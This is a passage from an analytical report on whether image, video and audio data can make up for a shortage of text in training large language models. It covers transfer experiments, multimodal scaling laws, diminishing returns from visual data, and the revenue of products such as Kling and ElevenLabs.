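| Active parameters | Language, images | Language, padding | Spatial, images | Spatial, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 22.0 | 22.0 | 15.4 | 15.1 |
| 128 million | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 20.7 |
| 340 million | 30.0 | 29.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
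| 590 million | 34.0 | 34.4 | 28.1 | 27.0 |
| 874 million | 37.0 | 36.6 | 30.3 | 29.1 |
| 3 billion | 46.3 | 45.8 | 44.3 | 39.9 |

The language averages never differ by more than 0.8 points. Individual benchmarks differ more, but in both directions. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with pictures was 4.3 points ahead on a test of social reasoning and 4.2 points behind on a set of logic problems. Its score on the logic problems fell by 2.8 points between the last two saved versions, so differences of this size may well be noise.

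### Where the pictures did help

The spatial results are the best evidence of transfer from images to text. The largest model with pictures scored 4.4 points higher than its twin on problems that contained no images at all. Wu and colleagues tested the pair at 13 points during training and found that the lead was most persistent in three of the six groups:

- **Localisation**, where the model identifies objects in a described scene from their attributes and positions, with an average lead of 2.9 points.
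- **Navigation**, where it follows a route or finds its way through a written maze, with an average lead of 3.0 points.
- **Symbolic planning**, where it lists the moves needed to stack blocks in a given order, with an average lead of 5.2 points.

In the other three groups (spatial relations, geometry and everyday physical knowledge), the average lead was within 0.6 points of zero. The researchers suggest that pictures help a model keep track of an arrangement as it changes. A model can solve many of the other problems with verbal rules or facts that people have written down.

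On the harder block-stacking problems, which had 5 to 12 blocks, the model with pictures succeeded 16.6% of the time and its twin without pictures 13.0%. In one problem with ten blocks, the model with pictures listed all 18 moves correctly, building from the bottom up, while its twin stopped after six legal moves with only one of the nine required placements made. The model with pictures was better at working towards the whole tower, but it also broke the rules about twice as often, in many cases by trying to pick up a block that had another on top of it.

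The 4.4-point lead probably overstates the effect, because it comes from the end of training, when the gap was unusually wide. The lead averaged about 1.9 points over all 13 tests, and in three of them the two models were practically level. The team trained each model only once, so nobody knows how much the lead would vary between runs. It also didn't grow steadily with model size. It was 3.6 points at 128 million parameters and zero at 340 million. Some real transfer is likely, because the results in navigation and planning consistently went in the same direction and the July result was similar, but the size of the transfer is much less certain.

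### Reasons to expect more

One argument for a larger effect is that people write down only a small part of what happens. Tong and colleagues call text "a lossy compression of reality." A sentence about a glass falling off a table, for example, omits nearly all of the motion. Images and video record much of what text leaves out, so a model that trains on them might learn things about physics, geometry and cause and effect that text cannot teach.

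Text already teaches models a good deal about space and everyday physics. Spatial scores for the padding models, which never received a picture, rose from 15 to 40 as the models grew from 71 million to 3 billion parameters, a much larger gain than pictures added at any size. On a test of everyday physical problems, such as how to use or support an object, the largest padding model scored 57.5 and the matching model trained with pictures scored 61.2. Video may well contain knowledge that no text contains, but the experiments haven't found much of it in models' answers to written questions.

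A second argument is that researchers have used the wrong training objective. Wu and colleagues counted errors only on text, so their models never had to predict anything about a picture. A model that must predict the picture may learn more from it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*. They prepared a collection of scientific PDFs in two ways. For one set of models, they used software to extract the text, about 80 billion tokens. For the other, they rendered the same pages as images, discarded the blank areas and kept about 20 billion visual tokens. They then trained existing models further on one version or the other, along with the same 100 billion tokens of other text. The models that received page images had to predict an encoder's description of the next image patch by picking the right one from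 a batch of alternatives.

Training on page images produced better scores than training on extracted text in all 16 comparisons, which covered four text-only reasoning benchmarks and four base models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. The advantage was between 2.1 and 3.2 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and less than one point on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. Here, visual data improved general reasoning with a quarter as many tokens for the same documents. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a scientific model from another team that has already adopted the method, adding page images to complement the model's text training.

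But the pages are pictures of writing from documents that a developer could already have used as text, so the method gets more out of an existing source instead of adding a new one. That is still useful when documents are scarce, particularly for those with many equations and tables, which extraction software garbles. The advantage was largest in examples with many figures, equations and tables, and disappeared where plain text dominated. Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method would work on natural images or video, which make up most of the visual data stock. Their experiments also relied on models that had already learned language from text.

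Some evidence suggests that a better training objective is not enough to make ordinary video improve text prediction. The models in the 520-billion-token experiment had to reconstruct images and video frames, but they predicted text only as well as the text-only model did. A different method of predicting video might do better.

The third reason for optimism is scale. Competition between modalities weakened in larger models in the 2023 experiments, and the largest spatial gains in both Tencent studies came from the largest models. However, weaker competition would only let a developer add images without losing language ability. It would not by itself improve that ability. And while the benefit on image-text examples grew steadily with compute, the gap on plain text stayed at zero, so there is no upward trend to extrapolate.

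### Reasons to expect little

One reason to doubt that it does is that pictures and words often don't describe the same thing. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) studied what a model can learn from paired data, where both modalities describe the same thing, and from unpaired data. In one experiment, they gave small models images of digits and recordings of spoken digits. Part of the task was to add a digit in the image to a digit in the recording and give the last digit of the sum, so neither the image nor the recording was any use alone. Extra unpaired images and recordings never improved performance on that part. The models began to learn it only after seeing about 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 pairs in total, counting repeats.

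Much online video resembles unpaired data. In a talking-head video, for example, the speaker says a lot, but little of it describes what is on screen. If the same rule holds for large models, hours of such footage would teach them little about how language relates to visual content.

The experiment was very different from language training, though, because its models had between about 500,000 and 210 million parameters and chose answers from a fixed list. Ma and Narayanan also found that once a model has enough pairs to work with both modalities, unpaired data helps with anything it can learn from one modality alone. Developers have large amounts of paired data, including the 100 billion captioned images in Meta's pipeline. Pairs may not always be necessary, either. After one model in the PDF experiment was trained on unlabelled page images, the average similarity between its representations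 of matching images and text was 0.91 instead of 0.63, where 1 means identical in direction. But that model, Qwen3.5, had already learned from images and text together, so it didn't have to learn the connection from scratch.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that language dominates multimodal models so heavily that visual information has little influence. It cites an analysis of VideoLLaMA-7B, a model that answers questions about video, which found that the model gave each text token 157 times as much weight as each visual token when producing an answer. The argument mainly concerns models in which developers attach a vision system to a finished language model and adjust only the connection between them. It applies less well to native multimodal training, where one model learns from text and images together from the start. The 8.1% benefit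 on image-text examples shows that natively trained models can make substantial use of pictures. But a model can do this without getting better at plain text, so the benefit doesn't establish the replacement claim.

The remaining objection is that a model has a limited number of parameters, and those it uses to represent textures and faces are not available for vocabulary and facts. Designers can reduce this problem by giving text and images partly separate parameters, as Tong and colleagues did, or by letting a mixture-of-experts model learn how to divide its parameters between the two, as the Tencent group did. These designs probably help explain why language ability held up in both groups' experiments.

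Separating parameters might also limit transfer, because a model may find it harder to use what it has stored in image parameters when it processes text. The available evidence suggests competition is the bigger concern. When Tong and colleagues replaced shared parameters with separate ones in part of the network, text perplexity improved from 15.9 to 15.1, although the change also gave the model more parameters. If sharing had greatly helped language, separation should have made text prediction worse.

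### How far the experiments are from the largest models

By the formula C = 6ND, the largest padding experiment used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the main multimodal runs by Tong and colleagues and the 30-billion-parameter speech model each used about 9 × 10²¹. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4, released in 2023, used between 2,000 and 3,500 times as much compute as these experiments. DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 1,700 times as much as the largest padding experiment. The training run forecast to exhaust the supply of text would use millions of times as much compute as any of these experiments.

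Some abilities appear only in larger models, even within the padding experiment. Models with pictures solved no block-stacking problems with five or more blocks below 874 million parameters, less than 1% at that size, and 16.6% at 3 billion. Transfer that doesn't appear at 3 billion parameters could still matter at 50 billion. These results don't rule that out, but they give developers little reason to count on it.

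The experiments also differ from a text shortage because the Tencent models and the 2023 models saw most of their training text only once. Visual data therefore had to add something that fresh text did not. A developer who has run out of new text would be repeating old text, so video would meet an easier standard: it would only have to be more useful than another pass over the same pages. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas in which pictures helped models learn the meanings of words when text was limited, although a small dataset is very different from trillions of tokens that a model has already seen several times. None of these teams has run a direct test, which would repeat a fixed collection of text until further passes stopped helping and then compare adding video with adding nothing.

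## What does each further amount of visual data buy?

Models gain most from the first visual data they train on. In one small language model, the first 20 billion visual tokens clearly improved its understanding of images and video, and the next 45 billion added almost nothing. Rarer skills, such as recognising household objects from countries with few photographs online, keep improving for much longer. Research groups have measured how fast visual datasets should grow as models get larger, but they disagree.

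### How researchers measure returns

Researchers find the compute-optimal split between model size and data by fixing a compute budget and training models of several sizes, each using the full budget. With 10²¹ FLOP, for example, the formula C = 6ND allows about 167 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, but only 42 billion for a model with 4 billion. Loss is high at both extremes of model size, so a graph of loss against size is U-shaped, and its lowest point gives the best size for that budget.

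Researchers then repeat this at several budgets and fit two power laws to the results:

N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponents a and b add to 1 because model size multiplied by the amount of data has to match the compute budget. If b is 0.5, a hundred times more compute calls for ten times more data, which is the square-root rule for text. If b is 0.63, the same increase in compute calls for 18 times more data and a model only 5.5 times larger.

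*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) was the first broad study of native models that take in images and text and produce text. The team, at Apple and Sorbonne University, trained 457 models, most with between 300 million and 4 billion parameters. The standard training mix was 45% captioned images, 45% documents that combine images with text, and 10% plain text.

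These models improved with compute at about the same rate as text-only models. Ten times more compute lowered the average loss by about 11%, close to the published rate for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The loss fell by about 13% on captions and about 9% on plain text. The best split was nearly even, with an a of 0.53 and a b of 0.47. The fitted formula predicted the loss of a larger, 8-billion-parameter model to within about 0.6% on average.

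The exponents are less certain than that accuracy suggests. When Shukor and colleagues refitted the formula to 100 random resamples of their results, the standard deviation was 0.09 for a and 0.06 for b. A difference of a few hundredths between two studies may therefore be due to chance.

### How fast visual data should grow

Tong and colleagues measured errors on text and on images separately, and found a much larger difference between text and images. For language, b was 0.53, and for vision it was 0.63, so they called vision "significantly more data-hungry than language".

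Other groups have not found the same gap. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) reports an even split between model size and data for both text and vision. For audio, it reports a b of 0.38, which means that larger models help more than more data. Wu and colleagues, in the July 2026 Tencent study, found the same preference for larger models with both text and multimodal data.

| Study and type of model | b for text | b for visual or multimodal data | Growth in that data for 100 times the compute |
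|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues, dense | 0.48 | 0.48 (captions) | 9 times |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | 0.53 | 0.63 | 18 times |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture-of-experts | 0.59 | 0.64 | 19 times |
| Wu and colleagues, mixture-of-experts | about 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.38 | 4 to 6 times |
| *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 times |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different skills. Shukor's and Wu's teams counted errors only on words, so their multimodal figures measure how well a model predicts the text around a picture. Tong's team measured how well a model predicts the picture itself, which may well take more examples to learn.

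That can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also disagree about plain text. For mixture-of-experts models, Tong's team put the text exponent at 0.59 and Wu's team at 0.35. Differences in method evidently shift the exponents by more than the gap between text and vision in any one study. Comparisons within a single study are fairer, and they lean slightly towards visual data growing faster. In Wu's experiments, b for multimodal data rose from 0.31 to 0.38 as the share of multimodal data increased. Shukor's team found values of 0.47 and 0.49 for the two mixes richest in captioned images, and 0.42 and 0.43 for the other two.

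### One model, two appetites

If Tong's exponents are right, they create a problem for anyone training one large model on both kinds of data. Since N ∝ C^a, the compute that suits a model of size N is proportional to N^(1/a). Substituting this into the formula for data gives:

D ∝ N^(b/a)

For language, b/a is 0.53/0.47, or about 1.13. For vision it is 0.63/0.37, or about 1.70. Dividing one amount of data by the other leaves a ratio that grows with model size:

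vision data / language data ∝ N^(1.70 − 1.13) = N^0.57

A model with 100 billion parameters is 100 times larger than one with 1 billion, so the ratio that suits it is about 14 times as high (100^0.57). For a model with 1 trillion parameters, the ratio is about 51 times as high (1,000^0.57). The ratio for the model with 1 billion parameters need not be one to one.

Suppose the smallest model needs 20 billion tokens of each kind. By the same exponents, the trillion-parameter model would need about 48 trillion text tokens and 2,500 trillion visual tokens, nearly as many visual tokens as Emu3.5's encoder would produce from all the video online. A developer who can't supply that much has to give the model less visual data than is optimal for its size, or choose a smaller model and overtrain it on language.

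The factor of 51 is sensitive to small errors in b. If b for vision were 0.60 instead of 0.63, the factor would fall to about 13. It also assumes that one model size must be optimal for both kinds of data. If a developer trained separate vision and language models with equal compute budgets, the ratio of vision to language data would grow only as C^0.10, so a millionfold increase in compute would raise the ratio about fourfold. Tong's team compared the efficiency of its models at budgets of up to about 10²¹ FLOP, while the trillion-parameter example would take roughly ten million times as much compute.

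Mixture-of-experts models ease the conflict. Many of their layers contain small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token, so the model can store more information without using more compute per token. The models in Tong's scaling experiments had 16 times as many experts as they used on any one token. In a similar model that learned during training how to use its experts, far more of them came to specialise in text than in images, which fits the idea that language benefits more from extra parameters.

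With the mixture-of-experts exponents, b/a is 0.59/0.41, or 1.44, for language and 0.64/0.36, or 1.78, for vision. The ratio of vision data to language data therefore grows as N^0.34, where N counts only the active parameters. It is about 5 times as high at 100 billion active parameters as at 1 billion, and about 10 times as high at 1 trillion. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters, it would be just under 4 times its value at 1 billion, compared with about 9 times for a dense model of that size.

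The gap narrows mainly because the language exponent rises. With a hundred times more compute, the optimal amount of training text grows about 15 times in a mixture-of-experts model and 11 times in a dense one. Developers who use an architecture that combines text and images more easily may therefore run out of text sooner.

### Two meanings of "data-hungry"

It is easy to read "data-hungry" as a reason to collect more data. It can also mean that each token does little good. The Chinchilla law shows why, because it implies that:

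b = α/(α + β)

Here β controls how quickly the penalty for too little data shrinks as the dataset grows, and α does the same for the penalty for too small a model. A low β produces a high b because the model learns slowly from each token and so needs a great deal of data. A developer who pays by the token then gets a poor return. A high α also produces a high b, because a modest increase in model size removes most of the size penalty and data becomes the better use of the remaining compute.

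Shukor's mixture-of-experts models had a b of 0.66, compared with 0.47 for the dense models, because their α was much higher, at 0.71 instead of 0.30. Their β was also slightly higher, at 0.37 instead of 0.34. Tong's team fitted a and b directly, without estimating α and β, so its results don't show which explanation applies to vision.

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* gives a more favourable estimate of what each token contributes. Its β is 0.51 for vision and 0.34 for text. Doubling the data therefore removes about 30% of the data penalty for vision and 21% for text. Halving the penalty takes about four times as much visual data, but nearly eight times as much text. The gains from visual data also run out sooner, since after a hundredfold increase in data, less than 10% of the vision penalty would remain, compared with about 21% of the text penalty.

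### How much text compute multimodal data saves

For a developer short of text, it matters more how much text training the multimodal data can replace. Wu and colleagues estimated this by comparing how much compute models trained on a mix and models trained on text alone need to reach the same text loss. They fitted one family of curves to text-only runs and to runs with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 multimodal tokens per text token. The mixed runs needed 4.7%, 9.8% and 16.9% more total compute.

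Those percentages are smaller than the 10%, 20% and 30% that the developer would spend by simply adding the multimodal tokens to the original text run. So the mixed models could reach the target with somewhat less compute spent on text. As percentages of the text-only budget, the amounts work out as follows:

| Multimodal tokens per text token | Compute spent on multimodal tokens | Text compute saved | Extra compute in total |
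|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 18.3% | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| 0.3 | 27.0% | 10.1% | 16.9% |

The saving shrinks quickly. At first, each unit of compute spent on multimodal tokens saves about half a unit of text compute. Between ratios of 0.2 and 0.3, each additional unit saves less than a fifth of a unit. The exact decline is uncertain because the estimates come from only three mixes and have no published margins of error, but in all three, the multimodal tokens use more compute than they save on text.

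Cutting the compute spent on text doesn't cut the number of text tokens by the same proportion, because a model can also use less compute by being smaller. If text tokens scale with compute to the power of 0.35, Wu's exponent for text, then spending 10.1% less compute on text means using only about 4% fewer text tokens. A run with 250 billion text tokens would save roughly 9 billion of them by adding about 72 billion multimodal tokens. Wu's team also cautions that its rule doesn't guarantee the same loss if the model size or the number of text tokens is fixed.

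Even this small saving probably comes from the words that accompany the images, because in the padding experiment by Wu and colleagues the images made almost no difference to the loss on plain text. A developer could probably save as much by training on the captions and documents without the images.

In Tong's scaling runs, whether multimodal training helped or hurt performance on text depended on the model's architecture. At 10²¹ FLOP, the dense multimodal model had slightly lower perplexity on web text than its text-only counterpart (13.3 against 13.6), while the mixture-of-experts multimodal model had slightly higher perplexity than its counterpart (12.3 against 12.0).

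### Starting from a finished language model

Most of these experiments trained models from scratch, but a developer who has run short of text already has models that have learned language. Starting from one of them greatly reduces the multimodal data needed. In *NaViL* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model trained from scratch on captioned images needed more than ten times as much data as one built on an existing language model to reach a comparable loss.

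Shukor and colleagues made a similar comparison with a 1-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on more than 2 trillion text tokens. A model trained from scratch caught up with it on captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but they estimated that catching up on plain text and illustrated documents might take up to 1 trillion. Much of a long multimodal run from scratch evidently goes into learning language, which models learn slowly from visual data.

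In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested what ordinary video adds to an existing language model. Mid-training is large-scale training that comes after pretraining and before the model learns to follow instructions. The team, mostly at Meta, started with Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and trained it on YouTube clips without captions, speech or any other text.

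Each clip consisted of 16 frames taken five seconds apart. The model learned to predict an encoder's description of the next visual token. The full dataset contained 7 million clips and 64.4 billion tokens, spanning about 155,000 hours of footage. The team then used 3.9 million images with text to teach the model to answer questions. A comparison model had the same question-answering training but no video stage.

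| Average score | Without video | With video | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 image benchmarks | 48.7 | 53.8 | +5.1 |
| 4 video benchmarks | 49.7 | 52.6 | +2.9 |
| 14 text benchmarks | 48.0 | 48.9 | +0.9 |

The image and video scores improved on every benchmark. The largest gain was on questions about charts, where accuracy rose from 43.8% to 52.0%. On a test of long first-person videos of tasks, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 50.0%.

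Nearly all of this gain came early. After 30% of training, or 19.5 billion tokens, the image average had risen 4.9 points and the video average 3.1. The remaining 45 billion tokens changed each average by less than half a point. By then the model had trained on clips spanning roughly 47,000 hours, less than 1% of the length of Emu3.5's video collection.

The text improvement is within the noise. Almost all of it comes from three reasoning benchmarks whose scores varied by as much as 9 points during training. The biggest contribution was a 5.5-point lead on BBH, a set of varied reasoning problems, but Hwang and colleagues saw an 11.7-point difference on BBH between two question-answering runs that started from the same model. Both models also had a lower text average than the original Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 51.4, because the question-answering stage had weakened their mathematics and reasoning.

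Hwang's team also trained models to predict AI-written captions of the frames, which worked no better. Predicting the caption of the next frame gave similar image and video scores and a text average 1.5 points lower. Predicting the caption of the current frame left the image average almost where it started. If larger models behave the same way, a developer can save money by skipping captioning, which has limited how much of the largest open video collection researchers can use.

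It is less clear what the model learned from the video. The gains were larger on still images than on video, and especially large on charts and documents, which are not the main content of YouTube. The early training may mostly have taught the language model to read the encoder's output, which any large set of pictures might teach. Hwang's team proposes shuffling the frames to test whether their order matters. If shuffled clips work equally well, the model isn't learning how scenes change over time.

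A larger model might keep improving for longer. Tian and colleagues combined language models of 0.5, 1.8 and 7 billion parameters with visual encoders of different sizes. Enlarging the encoder eventually stopped helping each language model, but the larger language models kept benefiting for longer. The experiment varied the size of the encoder rather than the amount of data, but it suggests that a small language model can make only limited use of visual information. This may partly explain the early plateau at 1.7 billion parameters.

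### From 10 billion images to 100 billion

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google (2025) gathered 100 billion images with accompanying text from the web, ten times more than the largest dataset previously reported. They trained models on this data to match images with text, which is a common way to make the visual encoders that developers attach to language models.

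Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, made up of either 1 billion different pairs shown 100 times each, 10 billion pairs shown ten times each, or 100 billion pairs shown once. The compute was therefore the same, and the experiment compares new images with repeated ones.

Increasing the number of different pairs from 10 billion to 100 billion made no statistically significant difference on standard benchmarks (p = 0.9, where values below 0.05 usually count as significant). The largest model's accuracy at classifying common objects rose from 70.4% with 1 billion pairs to 74.4% with 10 billion, and then only to 75.1% with 100 billion. For familiar subjects, training on the same pictures ten times was about as useful as training on ten times as many pictures.

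Tests of less familiar subjects gave a different result. On a test of identifying where photographs of household items come from, the medium-sized model's score rose from 35.9% with 10 billion pairs to 41.7% with 100 billion. The improvement across all the tests of cultural diversity was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Performance also improved more in languages that are rare online than in common ones. Telugu, for example, makes up less than 0.04% of the web, so ten times more data gives the model many more examples to learn from.

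Developers can get some of these benefits without collecting more data. Wang and colleagues repeated examples in seven rare languages until each language made up 1% of the training data. Results in those languages improved, while results in common languages fell slightly. By contrast, keeping only the 5 billion English image-text pairs that matched best raised scores on standard tests but lowered them on tests of cultural diversity. A developer who filters strictly and relies on standard tests could easily conclude that more images are useless.

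The gains also didn't carry over to a model that generates text. Wang's team attached the medium-sized encoders to PaliGemma, a small Google model that answers questions about images, and tested them on tasks such as captioning and reading text. The average scores were 73.6, 72.7 and 73.9 for encoders trained on 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs. The experiment held compute constant and used fairly small encoders, so it can't show what a much larger model would gain from the same images. But scores on standard tests began to flatten at 10 billion images, or 0.1% of the estimated 10 trillion in existence.

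### Lower loss and useful abilities

Scaling laws predict loss, but customers and researchers want abilities, which don't always improve when loss falls. A model that predicts images may lower its loss by getting better at the texture of grass or carpet, which doesn't help it read an invoice. Shukor and colleagues compared three designs and found that those with lower loss also did better on questions about images, but average accuracy ranged only from 46.8% to 48.2%. They describe the link between loss and practical performance as an open question.

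An ability can also appear late in training. In the July Tencent experiments, Wu and colleagues repeatedly tested their largest model on TextVQA, which asks questions about writing in photographs, such as the name on a shop sign. In the run with 0.2 multimodal tokens per text token, the score stayed between 11% and 15% for the first 29 billion multimodal tokens, then rose to 28% by the end of the run, at 50 billion. The run with half as many multimodal tokens finished at 14%. The fitted loss curves are smooth, so they don't predict a rise like this.

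Other scores barely changed with the same doubling of multimodal data. Accuracy on mathematics problems with pictures was 41.0% with 25 billion multimodal tokens and 39.4% with 50 billion. The score on a general test of image understanding stayed at about 29%. An average over many benchmarks would hide both the sudden improvement in reading signs and the lack of improvement in mathematics.

So the plateaus in the video and image experiments are good evidence of diminishing returns for the abilities those teams tested, in models of the size they used. They are weaker evidence about abilities that need a larger model or more examples to appear. Before buying another trillion visual tokens, a developer needs to know which ability it wants to improve, how more data has affected that ability so far, and whether the same compute would achieve more elsewhere.

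Published experiments give little guidance at that scale. The largest controlled comparison, by Tong's team, used about half a trillion multimodal tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-Omni on more than six times as many, so commercial developers are training well beyond the range where outside researchers have measured returns.

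## Which products give developers a reason to want this data?

Video generation gives developers the clearest commercial reason to keep collecting more footage, but the best-documented product, Kling, loses money. The ability to read documents and operate computers probably contributes to far more revenue, but developers can teach it to models with a modest number of well-chosen images. Voice products sell well and use a lot of recorded speech, but they don't need pictures.

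The more varied its customers' requests are, the more data a product can use, so only products that take open-ended requests give developers a reason to keep scaling. Most invoices are alike, so a model that has trained on a few million of them will improve little with another million. Someone using a video generator, though, might ask for a heron landing on a frozen canal or a wedding in 1920s Lagos, and the model has to get the movement, the clothes and the light right.

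### Reading documents, charts and screens

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the ability to interpret images as part of their general assistants and agents. An agent that operates a computer takes a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and takes another screenshot to see the result. Developers earn money from these images when customers pay by the token, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay this way, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. If a task takes 100 screenshots at 1,000 tokens each, the customer pays for 100,000 tokens of images, and the developer can earn that money without new training images.

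The share of revenue that depends on vision is hard to estimate. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that in the year to the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier. They used its Claude models for coding, research, analysis and other complex work. Research and analysis often involve PDFs and charts, but much coding needs no images.

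The training data is unusually easy to make. A web page's code specifies the words on the page and the position of every button, so a developer can display the page and get a screenshot with correct labels. Charts drawn from a spreadsheet can be labeled the same way. A screenshot of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is 4,096 tokens at Emu3.5's rate, so 100 million such screenshots would be about 0.4 trillion tokens, little more than 1% of what Kimi K2.5 was trained on. The small models of Hwang's team and the Tencent group needed only tens of billions of visual tokens to get much better at reading charts and signs.

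An agent has to learn whole tasks, such as the sequence of clicks that gets an expense claim approved, and records of these are scarcer. A developer can pay people to demonstrate the tasks, or let the model practise on a copy of the software and check whether it succeeded. Both methods cost money, but neither requires much of the world's video. The main exception is screen-recorded tutorials, in which people explain what they are doing as they use software. Developers also have to replace old screenshots as software changes, but that doesn't require an ever-larger collection.

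### Voice assistants and translation

ElevenLabs, which specialises in synthetic speech, shows how much customers will pay for voice. Dina (2026), in *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs*, put its revenue at a reported $600 million in July. *ElevenLabs in early talks to raise at $33B valuation, report says* (Noizii, 2026) put its annual recurring revenue at a reported $700 million by November. Businesses account for 55% of revenue, ElevenLabs (2026) announced in September, and much of the growth comes from voice agents that talk to a company's customers and staff.

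A voice product needs recordings of many speakers, accents and languages, preferably with transcripts, and a translation product also needs matching speech or text in different languages. The best-documented dataset, the roughly 88 million hours of audio Alibaba used to train Qwen3.5-Omni, equals between a third and two-thirds of the public audio that Epoch AI counted outside video. A developer that wanted several times as much would need private calls or the soundtracks of videos.

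Video soundtracks would provide plenty of audio. The estimated 10 trillion seconds of online video contain up to 2.8 billion hours of sound, about 30 times Alibaba's total. At 6.25 tokens a second, that comes to roughly 63 trillion tokens, compared with about 2,800 trillion for the frames by Emu3.5's method. Demand for better voice products could therefore give a developer a reason to train on the sound from every online video, but not on the images.

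It is less clear whether customers would notice the extra audio. ElevenLabs released its first speech model in 2022, when investors valued the company at $9 million, so it presumably built a voice it could sell without an enormous dataset. Its newer agents also depend on connections to each client's records and systems, which more recordings wouldn't improve. More audio would probably help most with rare languages, which gained more than common ones from extra images in the Google experiment.

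Voice also takes little compute to process. An hour-long call is 22,500 audio tokens at Alibaba's rate, while an hour of video is about a million tokens at Emu3.5's rate.

### Generating images

OpenAI and Google include image generation in their chatbots, so a subscription doesn't show what the customer would pay for pictures alone. The Chinese company Kuaishou offers an image model, Kling Image O1, under the same brand as its video generator. These arrangements make image generation the hardest of the four products to value.

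The case for broad data is stronger for image generators than for documents. A model can't accurately draw a regional dish or a traditional garment it has never seen. If generators resemble the recognition models in the Google experiment, they will keep getting better at such subjects as their training data grows well beyond 10 billion images. At 1,024 tokens an image, the 100 billion captioned images in Meta's pipeline would come to about 100 trillion tokens, three times the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro's whole pretraining dataset.

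But common subjects need far fewer images, and some of what customers want from an image generator comes from other kinds of data. Tong and colleagues, for example, improved image generation with text. Similarly, to learn an edit such as removing a lamp post from a photograph, a model needs matching pictures with and without the post, which a developer can make by altering photographs it already has.

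### Generating video

Kuaishou, which runs one of China's largest short-video apps, released the AI model Kling in June 2024. It sells subscriptions to individual creators and API access to companies that want to use the model in their own software. In 2025, Kling had revenue of about RMB1.1 billion ($160 million at the filing's exchange rate) and a net loss of RMB1.9 billion, according to Kuaishou's stock-exchange filing *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026).

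Revenue passed RMB650 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier (Kuaishou, May 2026). In the second quarter it passed RMB850 million, more than three times as much as a year earlier (Kuaishou, August 2026), but that was only 2.4% of the group's revenue.

Most of this year's growth seems to have come before April. According to the filing, Kling's annualised revenue in March (that month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $500 million. Three months at that rate would bring in $125 million, or about RMB850 million, roughly what Kling earned in the second quarter.

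Leaked figures suggest that competition for customers gives Kling's developer a reason to want this data. Three of Kling's largest overseas customers spent less in April because of competition, according to data that 温 and 李 (2026), two reporters at a Chinese business newspaper, obtained for *冲刺“全球视频大模型第一股”！每经独家透视可灵AI*. API access brought in about 60% of revenue in the first quarter, and a few very large customers accounted for over 80% of that, so roughly half of Kling's revenue depends on a handful of companies. One investor told the reporters that overseas customers generally buy from several suppliers, so they can easily move work to a better or cheaper model.

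Kling's serving cost is not public, but its losses give some idea of the economics. By December 2025, Kling had more than 60 million users and had generated over 600 million videos, according to Kuaishou's *Kling AI Annualized Revenue Run Rate Hits USD240 Million in December 2025* (2026). Its combined loss for 2024 and 2025 was RMB2.4 billion, or about RMB4 ($0.60) per video. The loss reflects spending on research, training and staff as well as the computing for each clip. A source familiar with Kling told 温 and 李 that it would probably first break even in the fourth quarter of 2028. OpenAI's rival Sora, which has since closed, did worse. It used about $1 million of compute a day and earned about $2 million in total, according to CIW's *Kling AI hits RMB850M as Kuaishou secures RMB19B round*.

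Investors have mixed views on higher spending. Kuaishou's shares fell by as much as 14% in March after it said that capital spending could reach RMB26 billion in 2026, about RMB11 billion more than in 2025, Lim reports in *Kuaishou shares fall as AI spending overshadows solid earnings*. The increase mainly pays for computing power for Kling and other models, servers and data centres, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Kuaishou Slides as AI Spending Plans Overshadow Annual Profit Gain*. Yet in July investors agreed to put about $2.8 billion into Kling at a valuation of roughly $18 billion, or 36 times its annualised revenue in March. ElevenLabs' $22 billion valuation in September was a similar multiple of its revenue. At such valuations, a developer can profit from a multimodal product's growth long before the product is profitable.

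These investors are betting on a much larger market. 温 and 李 cite a forecast by the brokerage GF Securities that revenue from AI video models will rise from $1.2 billion in 2025 to $7.7 billion in 2026 and perhaps more than $82.7 billion in 2030. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that scaling as far as is feasible by 2030 would depend on developers' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Current sales are far below that, with Kling and ElevenLabs together earning about $1.2 billion a year.

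Video generation does have the open-ended demand that justifies a growing dataset, and each new feature changes which footage is useful:

- Kling added 4K output in the second quarter, and a model learns fine detail best from high-resolution footage, which rules out many ordinary uploads.
- Kling 2.6 produces sound and pictures together, so it needs videos with their original sound, not ones with music added afterwards.
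- Kling 4.0, which Kuaishou (2026) unveiled in September, produces clips of up to 30 seconds. Long clips call for long, uninterrupted shots, and heavily edited videos contain few of those.

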